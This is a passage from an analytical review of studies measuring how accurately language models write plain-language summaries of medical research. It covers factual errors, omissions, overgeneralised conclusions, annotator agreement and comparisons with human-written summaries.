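GPT-3 did much worse when it had to combine several trials. Shaib and colleagues gave it the studies behind 50 Cochrane reviews and had three other medical experts compare its conclusions with the reviewers'. The studies supported most of its conclusions, but more than half differed from the reviewers'. GPT-3 usually reported that the treatment helped, while the reviewers were more cautious. These summaries were technical, but a patient who asks a model what the research shows about a treatment is asking for the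 same kind of synthesis.

### Errors in Spanish, French and Farsi

Many patients need a plain version in a language other than English. *Multilingual Simplification of Medical Texts* (Joseph, Kazanas and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiCochrane, a collection built from Cochrane abstracts and their plain summaries in English, Spanish, French and Farsi. Models turned English sentences from the abstracts into plain sentences in each language. Annotators rated 100 outputs from each system for factual errors, from 0 (none) to 2 (severe), without knowing which system had produced them. They also rated the human references.

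| Source of the plain sentence | English | Spanish | French | Farsi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, writing directly in the language | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3 in English, then machine translation | – | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| mT5, fine-tuned on closely matching Cochrane pairs | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.30 | 0.65 |
| Flan-T5, without fine-tuning | 0.39 | 1.22 | 1.11 | – |
| Human reference | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.87 |

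The smaller models, mT5 and Flan-T5, made more serious errors in other languages than in English. GPT-3's near-perfect error score in Spanish is misleading, because annotators reported that its output in other languages was sometimes a word-for-word translation of the technical sentence. They rated its Spanish as too difficult, at 0.90 on a scale where 0 is ideal and 2 is far too hard. When GPT-3 simplified the text in English and a translation program then translated it into Spanish, the result was easier to read, but the error score rose to 0.44. Joseph and colleagues later described the same trade-off for Alpaca.

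Abbreviations caused errors in every system. In one French output, mT5 correctly translated "cardiovascular disease" but gave its abbreviation as AVC, which means stroke. In a Spanish output, Flan-T5 made several errors when the source compared two contraceptives, a sponge and a diaphragm, with rates of 24.5 and 10.9. It wrote about "respiratory assistance", apparently because the diaphragm is also a breathing muscle. It also turned the sponge into a secretion of the bladder and changed 24.5 to 2.4.

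Annotators also marked errors in the human references, which scored worse than GPT-3 in Farsi. Annotators who compare single sentences may count the writers' explanations and omissions as errors. These annotators were linguistics students without medical training, so they may have missed subtle medical errors and marked acceptable explanations as wrong. A model's score is easier to interpret when compared with the human score for the same language than with a perfect score of zero.

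### How far annotators agree

Annotators can mark where a plain version departs from its source and classify the change. Their annotations also allow a fair comparison of models when the same people apply the same rules to all of them. Annotation is less reliable for estimating how many summaries are wrong, because trained annotators often disagree about whether a change matters.

Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic such as kappa, which is 0 if annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Joseph and colleagues used a version for FactPICO that assumes a guesser would pick every rating equally often:

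kappa = (P − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

P is the share of cases in which both annotators chose the same rating, and k is the number of possible ratings. For the trial findings, kappa was 0.47 and k was four, so P was about 0.60. The two students therefore rated about 40% of the findings differently, though many of these disagreements may have been between neighbouring ratings, such as "accurate" and "slightly inaccurate".

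For the 48 additions that both students noticed, kappa was 0.86 for whether the addition was factual. They agreed less on what counted as an addition (0.65), so spotting a change seems to be harder than judging it.

An error rate can depend heavily on how annotators' judgements are combined. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians separately reviewed 250 possible omissions that software had flagged in model-written summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician considered 56.4% of them clinically meaningful, but only 28.4% were clinically meaningful to both. FactPICO's counts include any non-factual addition that either student marked, although most of its summaries had only one annotator.

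Large differences between models can be reliable despite this much disagreement. Alpaca made a non-factual addition in 8 of 115 summaries and GPT-4 in 36, and changing a few borderline judgements would not close that gap. Llama-2's total was only 8 higher than GPT-4's, at 44, so the evidence that it was worse on this measure is weak.

Subtle changes of meaning are the hardest to measure. Crowd workers who graded news and Wikipedia sentences for Devaraj and colleagues reached an agreement of 0.64 on deletions but only 0.20 on substitutions, on a scale similar to kappa. Substitutions were rare, and a few disagreements about a rare error sharply lower the statistic, but the low agreement is still a reason to be cautious about any precise rate of altered claims.

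Training can raise agreement. The FactPICO students agreed poorly on their first 30 summaries, so the team rewrote the instructions and had the students discuss their disagreements. Agreement on the comparator then reached 0.73, though on only 15 new summaries. In *PERCS* (Salvi, Chawla and colleagues, 2025), two physicians corrected 2,000 summaries that GPT-4 had drafted for four kinds of reader. They looked for 11 types of error, such as calling an anti-inflammatory drug a "painkiller" or turning "may help" into "proven cure". After two rounds of practice and discussion, their agreement on 420 sentences was 0.99. Two people can therefore learn to apply one standard very consistently, but another pair of physicians might have settled on a different standard.

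### What annotators find in newer models

FactPICO, INFOLOSSQA and MultiCochrane evaluated models that are now very old. Newer annotation studies cover better models, but tasks and scoring differ too much between studies to calculate a rate of improvement.

*Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor, 2025) describes 2,659 annotations of sentences that language models simplified for a 2024 competition. The original sentences came from scientific abstracts in medicine and other fields. About 69% of the annotations recorded at least one error, counting errors of grammar and formatting. The competition included some weak systems, since 5.3% of the annotations recorded strings of random words.

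| Error | Share of annotations |
|---|---|
| Loss of important information | 19.6% |
| New information that the reader does not need | 15.7% |
| Contradiction of the source | 13.5% |
| Overgeneralisation | 11.5% |
| Conflict with general knowledge | 0.9% |

Loss of information was the most common error, as it was in the earlier studies. The annotators often disagreed about content errors, with kappa values between 0.02 and 0.26, so the ranking of error types by frequency is more useful than the exact percentages. When a sentence came up twice, one annotator gave it the same labels only 56% of the time.

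Williams tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on records from the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov. The models wrote separate summaries for clinicians, patients and insurers. One annotator scored 51 outputs from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average was 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims, 2.29 for getting numbers and other facts right and 2.73 for conveying statistics correctly. Williams takes the 1.55 average as evidence that all three models regularly go beyond the trial record. But the instructions prohibited any outside information, so the annotator may have marked down explanations that would help a patient. Because there was only one annotator, we also can't tell how much the low score reflects one person's standard.

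The best result for newer models comes from a task other than simplification. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared how models and experts answered questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no unsupported or distorted statements in 75 answers each, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano made seven. In 62 cases, GPT-5 included information that the experts had not mentioned, and the papers supported it every time. GPT-5 also made 67 omissions, compared with 66 by GPT-5 Nano.

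Those answers were for specialists, and rewriting for patients gives a model more chances to distort a claim because it has to replace the technical words. Still, the results suggest that false statements have become much rarer in the strongest models, but omissions have not. *OmitEHR* also found frequent omissions in hospital summaries, with both clinicians confirming at least one that mattered in 24 of 25. A reviewer who checks a plain summary only for false statements would miss these omissions, as well as the comparator left out of the folate trial's summary.

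## Findings stated more broadly than the study supports

Overgeneralisation means stating a finding for more people or circumstances than the study supports. FactPICO's annotators found a case where GPT-4 turned a result about folate into one about healthy eating, but they did not count such cases separately. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often this happens in 4,900 summaries by ten language models. Summaries from most of the models contained broader conclusions than the original texts. The prompts asked for summaries but not for plain language, so the results are only indirect evidence about text for patients.

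### How the study identified broad claims

Peters and Chin-Yee took the 25 most recent research abstracts from each of eight leading journals, working back from December 2023. Four of the journals were medical, such as the *Lancet*, and four covered science more widely, such as *Nature*. The models wrote 4,300 summaries of these 200 abstracts, and three of the models also wrote 600 summaries of 100 full articles about clinical studies.

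Two experts marked each original and each summary as "generalised" if it stated a result as a generic, in the present tense, or as advice. A generic is a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantity such as "many" or "75%", for instance "statins reduce cardiovascular events". A model overgeneralised when its summary was generalised and the original was not.

| Change | Source | Model's summary |
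|---|---|---|
| To a generic | After hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis, aspirin "resulted in a significantly higher rate of symptomatic VTE within 90 days" than enoxaparin | "enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin in preventing symptomatic VTE" after these operations (LLaMA 3.3) |
| Past to present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more daily premature atrial contractions" | Drinking it "does not significantly increase" them (ChatGPT-3.5) |
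| Description to advice | Results "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet in secondary prevention" | The diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for patients with cardiovascular disease (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

VTE is a blood clot in a vein, and premature atrial contractions are early extra heartbeats. LLaMA's sentence about clots leaves out the 90-day limit and the patients' osteoarthritis. The distortion is greater in its version of a trial that tested dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people. The abstract concluded that either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA's version describes the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option", which omits the doses and the time limit and adds a claim about safety.

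The coffee sentence changed much less. Peters and Chin-Yee still count it as a broader claim because changing the past tense to the present extends the result from the people in the study to people now. Turning a finding into advice goes further, since the researchers may have avoided making a recommendation because they lacked the evidence. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* explains that guideline panels also word weak recommendations cautiously on purpose, partly because patients' values differ.

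Some of the examples contain a more serious change than the one they illustrate. In women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, but ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but it also turns an association into a cause. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of how well models support clinical claims with quotations, has separate labels for widening a claim's scope, increasing its certainty and turning association into causation. Under that scheme, the diabetes sentence would count as a causal error, and the coffee sentence might not count as an error.

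A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them. Agreement was high (kappa 0.79 to 0.95), presumably because tense and missing quantities are easy to see. The coders did not judge whether a broader claim was true. Utrecht University's press release for the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, still describes the conclusions as "inaccurate" in up to 73% of cases.

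### Results for the ten models

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had generalised conclusions. The table shows how many more each model's summaries had. The simple prompt asked only for a summary. The step-by-step prompt included the phrase "take a deep breath", which had improved accuracy in earlier research, and the accuracy prompt told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
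|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | – | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 2 | −1 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |

The paper's headline range of 26% to 73% covers only DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. If anything, it understates how often LLaMA 3.3, the worst model, broadened conclusions that were not already generalised. Only 80 of the abstracts had no generalised conclusions, and LLaMA 3.3 broadened 73 of those under the accuracy prompt.

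Nearly all the conclusions that GPT-4 Turbo broadened came from medical abstracts. With the simple prompt, it added 30 generalised conclusions to the 100 medical abstracts and only three to the 100 from the general science journals. It could add few to the science abstracts because 88 of them were already generalised. Medical journals tend to report results in the past tense and for a defined group of patients, and the models often removed those limits.

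However, the main measure depends heavily on tense. Peters and Chin-Yee give a detailed breakdown of the four older models for eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, the number of overgeneralised summaries exactly equals the number that changed from the past to the present tense. Generics were even more common, but a generic is in the present tense by definition. The totals therefore don't distinguish a harmless change like the coffee sentence from a misleading one like the claim about dulaglutide.

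### Comparison with human summaries

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also collected summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new research for clinicians. These expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalised conclusions. The models' summaries contained them significantly more often than the articles, and their odds of containing them were 4.85 times those of the expert summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

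The odds are the number of texts with a generalised conclusion divided by the number without one. An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another, as in this calculation from the study's counts for medical abstracts under the simple prompt.

| Text | Generalised | Not generalised | Odds | Odds ratio against the abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 80 | 0.25 | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo summaries | 50 | 50 | 1.0 | 4 |
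| LLaMA 3.3 summaries | 89 | 11 | 8.1 | 32 |

GPT-4 Turbo produced 2.5 times as many generalised texts as there were among the originals, but its odds ratio is 4. LLaMA 3.3 produced less than 4.5 times as many, and its odds ratio is 32 (39 in the paper's statistical model, which adjusts for other factors). An odds ratio of 4.85 therefore doesn't mean that models overgeneralise five times as often as people, although Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported it that way and the paper's abstract has similar wording. If 20% of the human summaries were generalised, for example, the same odds ratio would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries were, or 2.7 times as many.

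The combined figure also hides large differences between models. Based on the paper's regression results, the odds ratio relative to the human summaries was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude models, so it doesn't show how the models that overgeneralize least compare with human experts.

### Accuracy prompts, temperature and newer models

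Asking the models to be accurate raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.90 compared with the simple prompt (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek had the largest rise, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and added fewer generalisations than it did with the simple prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee tested only one wording of the accuracy prompt, and it did not mention tense, scope or the people studied, so a more specific instruction might work better.

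Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, so Peters and Chin-Yee recommend 0 when errors would have serious consequences. Most people who use a chatbot through its website cannot change the setting. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how certainty changes when models rewrite sentences. However, they found 9% to 20% more distortion at a temperature of 0, mostly towards greater certainty. Both results could be right because certainty and scope are different parts of a claim, but a low temperature is not a reliable safeguard for both.

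Newer models mostly did worse than older ones. Under the simple prompt, additions rose from 31 with LLaMA 2 to 69 with LLaMA 3.3, and from 14 with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 45 with ChatGPT-4o. ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception, with 21.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest using Claude to summarise research because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. This is good evidence for Claude 2 but weaker evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which made 20 additions. They count ChatGPT-4.5, which made 21 additions, among the models that overgeneralise. The p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real one) were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5. Both are above the threshold of 0.025 that they set to correct for multiple tests.

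### How readers and models interpret generics

A broad sentence does less harm if readers take it narrowly. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested how broadly 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 interpreted scientific findings. Each person read 18 one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine, which could appear as generics, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated on five-point scales how broadly each finding applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people", and how credible it was. Each model rated the same findings in 50 separate sets of chats.

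The table shows how ratings of the generic versions differed from those of laypeople, after statistical adjustment.

| Group | How broadly the finding applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Researchers in the relevant fields interpreted the generics more narrowly than laypeople did, and both models rated them as broader. A scientist may therefore write "statins reduce cardiovascular events" with limits in mind that a patient won't infer. However, the gap between laypeople and researchers was at most half a point, and participants saw the sentences without surrounding text. According to Peters and colleagues' supplementary tables, 179 of the 192 laypeople had a bachelor's degree, so the study can't show how patients with less schooling interpret generics.

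Across all participants, past-tense findings scored 0.36 points lower on breadth than generics, but the difference was considerably larger among psychologists and biomedical researchers than among laypeople. Peters and colleagues conclude that past-tense wording may not reliably stop the public from overgeneralising. This weakens the 2025 study's recommendation to have models summarise research in the past tense. It is also a reason to treat a change of tense alone as a fairly minor fault.

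Peters and colleagues asked people and models how best to report that a treatment had worked in a study. Of the people who chose a wording, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% preferred the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its responses, and the justification in one response was that hedging can "dilute the message". DeepSeek usually chose the wording most people preferred. These preferences fit the overuse of generics in model summaries, but they don't show what causes it.

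### Whether broadening is a fault

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, an essay on the 2025 study, Grawitch objects that summaries are supposed to broaden findings somewhat. Readers want to know what a finding means, and researchers themselves go beyond their results in their discussion sections. In his view, the study compares summaries with abstracts from elite journals and expert summaries for clinicians, which are both unusually restrained. It measures departures from the source's wording but cannot separate exaggeration from reasonable inference.

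Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this. They write that generalisations can be warranted and useful, and that members of the public want to know what results mean for them now. They also acknowledge that *Journal Watch* authors write for experts, and that press officers, who have more reason to promote a study, might overgeneralise more. They reply that someone who asks only for a summary should get the claims in the original text. Peters told Live Science that generalisation "can seem benign, or even helpful" until one notices that the meaning has changed.

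Abstracts may also be less cautious than Grawitch assumes. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an OpenAI language model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. A model that broadens a medical abstract may therefore be adding to an overstatement. However, the study measured the strength of claims rather than their scope, and it relied on a model's ratings.

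Grawitch is right that Peters and Chin-Yee's measure is too blunt to identify harmful summaries. Their coders would mark even "reduces" as generalised, though Cochrane uses that word when a systematic review has graded the evidence as high-certainty. A model that writes "is effective and safe" after reading one abstract has no such basis, and a patient outside the group studied could reasonably believe that the result applies to them.

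### Evidence on models from 2026

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the 2025 study using models released in 2026. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not reliably produce the same kinds of generalisation. He used a single article, Peters and Chin-Yee's own, and calls the result anecdotal.

In the closest systematic test, Belem and colleagues had models rewrite single sentences from research papers in the style of *The New York Times* and paraphrase sentences from radiology reports. They then used a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, to judge whether each new sentence expressed more or less certainty than the original. Its judgements matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual annotator's did.

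| Model | News style: more certain | News style: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

All three models increased the certainty of the radiology findings more often than they decreased it. When writing in news style, GPT-5.4 did the opposite, so the bias towards certainty depends on the model and the task. Journalists' sentences about the same scientific findings differed in certainty from the originals in only 23.9% of cases, but the journalists were not working under the same instructions as the models.

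Belem and colleagues also had five models, mostly smaller ones, work on 500 whole abstracts, a task closer to Peters and Chin-Yee's. The models made between 11% and 23% of the matched claims more certain, and did this at least three times as often as they made claims less certain. Belem and colleagues have not checked this test against human judgements as thoroughly as their single-sentence test.

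These results can't replace a test of scope, because a model can keep every "may" in a trial report and still leave out which patients the trial studied. LLaMA 3.3, the only model in both studies, broadened medical abstracts more than any other model tested in 2025. Yet it raised the certainty of only 12.3% of claims in the whole abstracts, the second-lowest rate of the five models, and it made single radiology sentences less certain more often than more certain.

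## Machine and human versions compared by experts and by readers

People who write plain language summaries also omit or change information, so researchers have compared their summaries with those written by models. Some researchers showed experts both versions without saying which was which, and others tested what lay readers learned from each. The experts mostly rated the machine versions at least as accurate as the human ones, but the results from lay readers conflict.

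### The PLABA competition of 2023

*Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* describes the PLABA competition, which ran in 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 competition, the organisers chose 40 consumer health questions and found ten relevant PubMed abstracts for each. Entrants could split or drop sentences but not merge them, so judges could always compare the plain text with a single source sentence.

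Three of the organisers each wrote a plain version of all 400 abstracts, and four hired science writers divided a fourth version among themselves. Hired experts then judged one abstract per question without knowing whether a person or a model had written each version. They gave marks of −1, 0 or 1 on several measures. Completeness is how much of the source's information the plain sentence keeps, and accuracy is the average of completeness and faithfulness. The organisers converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 100, so a mark of 0 became 50.

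Checking accuracy is slow, so the judges checked only three sentences per abstract for accuracy, which the organisers had picked as most relevant to the consumer's question. The table shows results from a second round of judging, the only round that included the human versions.

| Version | Faithfulness | Completeness | Accuracy | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLABA_1, the best system | 96.58 | 98.72 | 97.65 | 91.51 |
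| Average of the human versions | 96.26 | 96.16 | 96.21 | 93.56 |
| Human version 1 | 93.16 | 92.74 | 92.95 | 97.25 |
| Human version 2 | 97.86 | 96.58 | 97.22 | 96.68 |
| Human version 3 | 94.87 | 96.15 | 95.51 | 90.69 |
| Human version 4 | 99.15 | 99.15 | 99.15 | 89.62 |

PLABA_1, the organisers' own system, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to rewrite one sentence at a time. Each prompt included the earlier sentences and the system's plain versions of them. PLABA_1 scored above the human average for accuracy, but most of its lead came from completeness. A writer who deliberately leaves out a detail loses marks for completeness, even if readers are better off without it.

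The model, PLABA_1, scored almost the same for faithfulness as the human average. The published scores are consistent with 117 rated sentences, three from each of 39 abstracts. If a sentence loses one point for a mark of 0 and two for a mark of −1, PLABA_1 lost 8 points and the human versions lost 16, 5, 12 and 2, an average of 8.75. The human versions differed far more from one another than the model did from their average. The human version that lost 16 points was the simplest and the one that lost 2 was the least simple, although version 2 did well on both faithfulness and simplicity.

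The scores also depended on the judges. A different group of judges had given the same PLABA_1 output 94.87 for accuracy in the first round, almost three points less than it got in the second. That change is about twice the gap between the model and the human average, so the evidence that the model was more accurate than people is weak, though the evidence that it was about as accurate is much stronger. On three abstracts that the organisers assigned to more than one judge, the judges agreed closely on faithfulness (0.81, on a scale similar to kappa) but much less on sentence simplicity (0.17).

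A high average can also hide a serious failure. While rewriting the second sentence of one abstract, PLABA_1 continued the pattern of its prompt and made up the rest of the study, including numerical results that were consistent with one another. Ondov and colleagues didn't check every output for similar inventions, so they can't say how common these were.

### From a faithfulness score to a faulty abstract

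A score of 96.58 sounds nearly perfect, but an abstract has many sentences and a reader may rely on any of them. The share of faulty sentences depends on how severe the faults were. If the judges gave every faulty sentence a 0, each one cost 50 points on the converted scale:

share of faulty sentences = (100 − 96.58) ÷ 50 = 6.8%

If they gave every faulty sentence a −1, each one cost 100 points, and the share is 3.4%. The true figure lies between these two. The chance that an abstract of ten sentences contains at least one fault is then:

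chance = 1 − (1 − share)^10

This gives 29% for a share of 3.4% and 51% for a share of 6.8%. The same calculation for the human versions gives the following results.

| Version | Faithfulness | Faulty sentences | Ten-sentence abstracts with at least one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLABA_1 | 96.58 | 3.4% to 6.8% | 29% to 51% |
| Human average | 96.26 | 3.7% to 7.5% | 32% to 54% |
| Most faithful human version | 99.15 | 0.9% to 1.7% | 8% to 16% |
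| Least faithful human version | 93.16 | 6.8% to 13.7% | 51% to 77% |

The formula assumes that a fault in one sentence makes a fault in the next no more or less likely. This is probably wrong, because a difficult abstract is likely to cause several faults. If faults cluster, fewer abstracts contain one than the formula predicts, but the affected abstracts contain more. The calculation also treats the three chosen sentences as typical of the whole abstract, and it counts every sentence that fell short of full marks, even if the difference was harmless. The result is a rough estimate of how often a reader would meet any departure from the source, and the rate of harmful errors must be lower.

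### Accuracy and simplicity in 2024

In 2024, judges rated all 19 entries on every sentence of 400 new abstracts. The organisers paid for this larger evaluation instead of new human versions, so the 2024 scores have no human benchmark. They also added a score for brevity.

| Entry | Model | Accuracy | Completeness | Simplicity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAmsterdam_2 | BART trained on Cochrane summaries | 97.72 | 94.66 | 48.81 | 69.06 |
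| um_fhs_2 | GPT-4o mini, prompted with writing guidelines | 94.47 | 85.88 | 89.09 | 79.30 |
| UM_2 | GPT-4o | 93.07 | 81.18 | 92.32 | 87.55 |
| Yseop_2 | a smaller BART | 84.24 | 71.32 | 45.00 | 41.77 |
| UM_1 | Llama 3.1 70B | 74.40 | 77.25 | 70.44 | 59.03 |

The most accurate entry, UAmsterdam_2, was one of the hardest to read. Like Alpaca in FactPICO, it may have left much of the source's wording unchanged. The GPT-4o entry was the simplest and had the best overall score, but it lost three times as many points for accuracy as UAmsterdam_2. By the same conversion as before, 7% to 14% of the GPT-4o entry's sentences were faulty, compared with 2% to 5% of UAmsterdam_2's.

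Accuracy and simplicity do not always conflict. Yseop_2 and UM_1 scored badly on both, and Ondov and colleagues found no strong correlation between the two scores across abstracts. They advise choosing a more accurate system over a simpler one. This advice makes sense for choosing between um_fhs_2 and UM_2, since both are easy to read and um_fhs_2 is slightly more accurate. It makes less sense for UAmsterdam_2, whose readers would still struggle with much of the technical language.

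In another task at the 2024 competition, systems replaced or explained only the difficult terms. One GPT-3.5 entry scored 95.57 for the accuracy of its replacements and 98.54 for their simplicity, so a system that changes less text may do well on both. Finding the terms was harder. The two people who marked them for the organisers agreed only moderately on which ones a consumer would not understand, and the entries often missed terms or picked different ones.

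### Blinded ratings of whole summaries

Patients are more likely to see a short summary than an abstract rewritten line by line. Rinderknecht (2025), in *Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research*, compared summaries of 204 articles from *Cancers*, a journal that requires authors to write a summary for lay readers. ChatGPT-4 wrote two more for each article from its title, abstract and keywords, one using a simple prompt and the other using a longer prompt that also asked for a sixth-grade reading level. Two clinical experts compared each summary with the abstract, without knowing the summary's origin, and rated its accuracy from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).

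At least one expert gave a mark below 4 to 25 of the authors' own summaries (12%), but only four of the model's summaries from the simple prompt (2%) and two from the longer one (1%). The model's summaries were also easier to read, although those from the longer prompt had a median grade level of 12, twice the requested level.

But the design of the accuracy comparison favoured the model. The journal asks authors to explain why the research is needed, what they aim to achieve and how the findings may affect the research community. Both prompts included those instructions but also asked for the study's key findings. The top mark required all the abstract's essential information, so authors who followed the journal's instructions could lose marks for omitting the findings. The model also worked from the same abstract that the experts used to check it, while the authors knew their whole study.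 These results are good evidence that ChatGPT-4 could stay close to an abstract, but they don't show that researchers describe their own work less truthfully.

*ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) reports a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the existing one by more than a set margin, in this case one point on a ten-point scale. ChatGPT-4o wrote summaries from the abstracts of 18 recent Cochrane reviews, using a long prompt based on Cochrane's guidance. Eleven lay people and two members of a Cochrane editorial group rated these and the published human summaries without knowing who had written them.

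| Measure | ChatGPT-4o | Human |
|---|---|---|
| How well it informs the reader (median, 1 to 10) | 9 | 8 |
| How easy it is to read (median, 1 to 10) | 10 | 8 |
| Level of detail (median, 1 to 10) | 9 | 8 |
| Good enough to submit with the review | 64% | 36% |
| Summarises the results sufficiently | 94% | 61% |
| Describes the limitations of the evidence sufficiently | 64% | 36% |
| Flesch reading ease (median, higher is easier) | 43 | 43 |

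ChatGPT-4o did at least as well as the human writers on all of these measures. Assessors correctly identified only 20% of its summaries, so its results were not due to a preference for text they recognised as machine-written. They also found its summaries easier to read, though both groups had the same median reading-ease score, which the paper's scale rates as suitable for college graduates.

None of the outcomes measured whether the summaries agreed with the reviews. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues found that their early prompts led ChatGPT to invent content, omit content or change its meaning. They refined the prompt until the output seemed accurate, then left any remaining errors in the summaries for the trial. The two Cochrane assessors checked whether each summary covered the results and limitations sufficiently, but an assessor could still give a high score to a clear, well-organised summary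 that misreported a result.

Half of the ratings came from those two assessors, who co-wrote the paper and each rated all 36 summaries. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues recruited the lay assessors through personal networks and social media. The trial therefore shows that a small group of people liked the ChatGPT summaries and that the summaries followed Cochrane's template well, but it is weak evidence about how the public would understand them.

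### Tests of what readers understood

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, collected ratings and tested readers' understanding. GPT-4 wrote six summaries, each with a different prompt, for each of 50 biomedical abstracts that already had human-written plain summaries. Four prompts each stressed one quality (informativeness, simplicity, coherence or faithfulness), one stressed all four and one stressed none. The readers were 150 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. None had medical training or had taken graduate-level biology.

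Readers answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's motivation, methods and main results with the summary in view. They also rated how simple and coherent the summary was. They then wrote down what they remembered without being able to see it. Finally, they saw the summary next to the abstract and rated its faithfulness and other qualities.

The human and GPT-4 summaries received similar ratings, and the only significant difference was that readers rated the GPT-4 summaries written to be informative lower for useful background. But readers answered the multiple-choice questions significantly more accurately after reading the human summaries. The GPT-4 summaries had better readability scores, so a developer relying on those scores or on the ratings would not have known that people understood them less well. Readers rated the summaries from the prompt that stressed simplicity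 as the least simple.

Readers remembered slightly more from some of the GPT-4 versions than from the human summaries, but the difference was not significant. The paper's discussion section contradicts its own results when it reports that recall was also significantly better after human summaries.

The gap in understanding is less certain than it may seem from the 1,346 responses. Each person read only one of the seven kinds of summary, so about 21 people on average read each kind, and a few careful readers in one group could have affected its score. The main comparison also included people who had failed an attention check. Only 459 responses passed the check and fell within the middle half of completion times, but Guo and colleagues report a similar overall pattern in them. Careless answers are unlikely to explain the gap, because they would tend to hide a real difference.

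The questions could have favoured one version. Meta's Llama-3 wrote them, people checked them, and every version of a summary had the same three questions. A question about a detail that the human writer included and GPT-4 left out would lower GPT-4's score, even if its summary was clear and correct.

A larger trial found no difference in scores between readers of AI-assisted and human summaries. For *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*, Devane, Pope and colleagues randomly assigned adults to read either three summaries written with ChatGPT or the three published human summaries of the same reviews. The 453 people in the analysis answered a ten-item questionnaire. The average score was 88.9% in the AI group and 89.0% in the human group, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.9 to 2.0 percentage points. The trial's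 non-inferiority margin was 10 points.

This trial is the best-controlled comparison of understanding, because it randomly assigned readers to a version and both groups read summaries of the same reviews. But people had checked the AI summaries and corrected numerical errors before the trial, so the result applies to AI drafts with human review. The trial also covered only three reviews, and readers in both groups answered almost 90% of the questions correctly, which makes a small advantage for either version hard to detect.

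### Summaries written after a conversation

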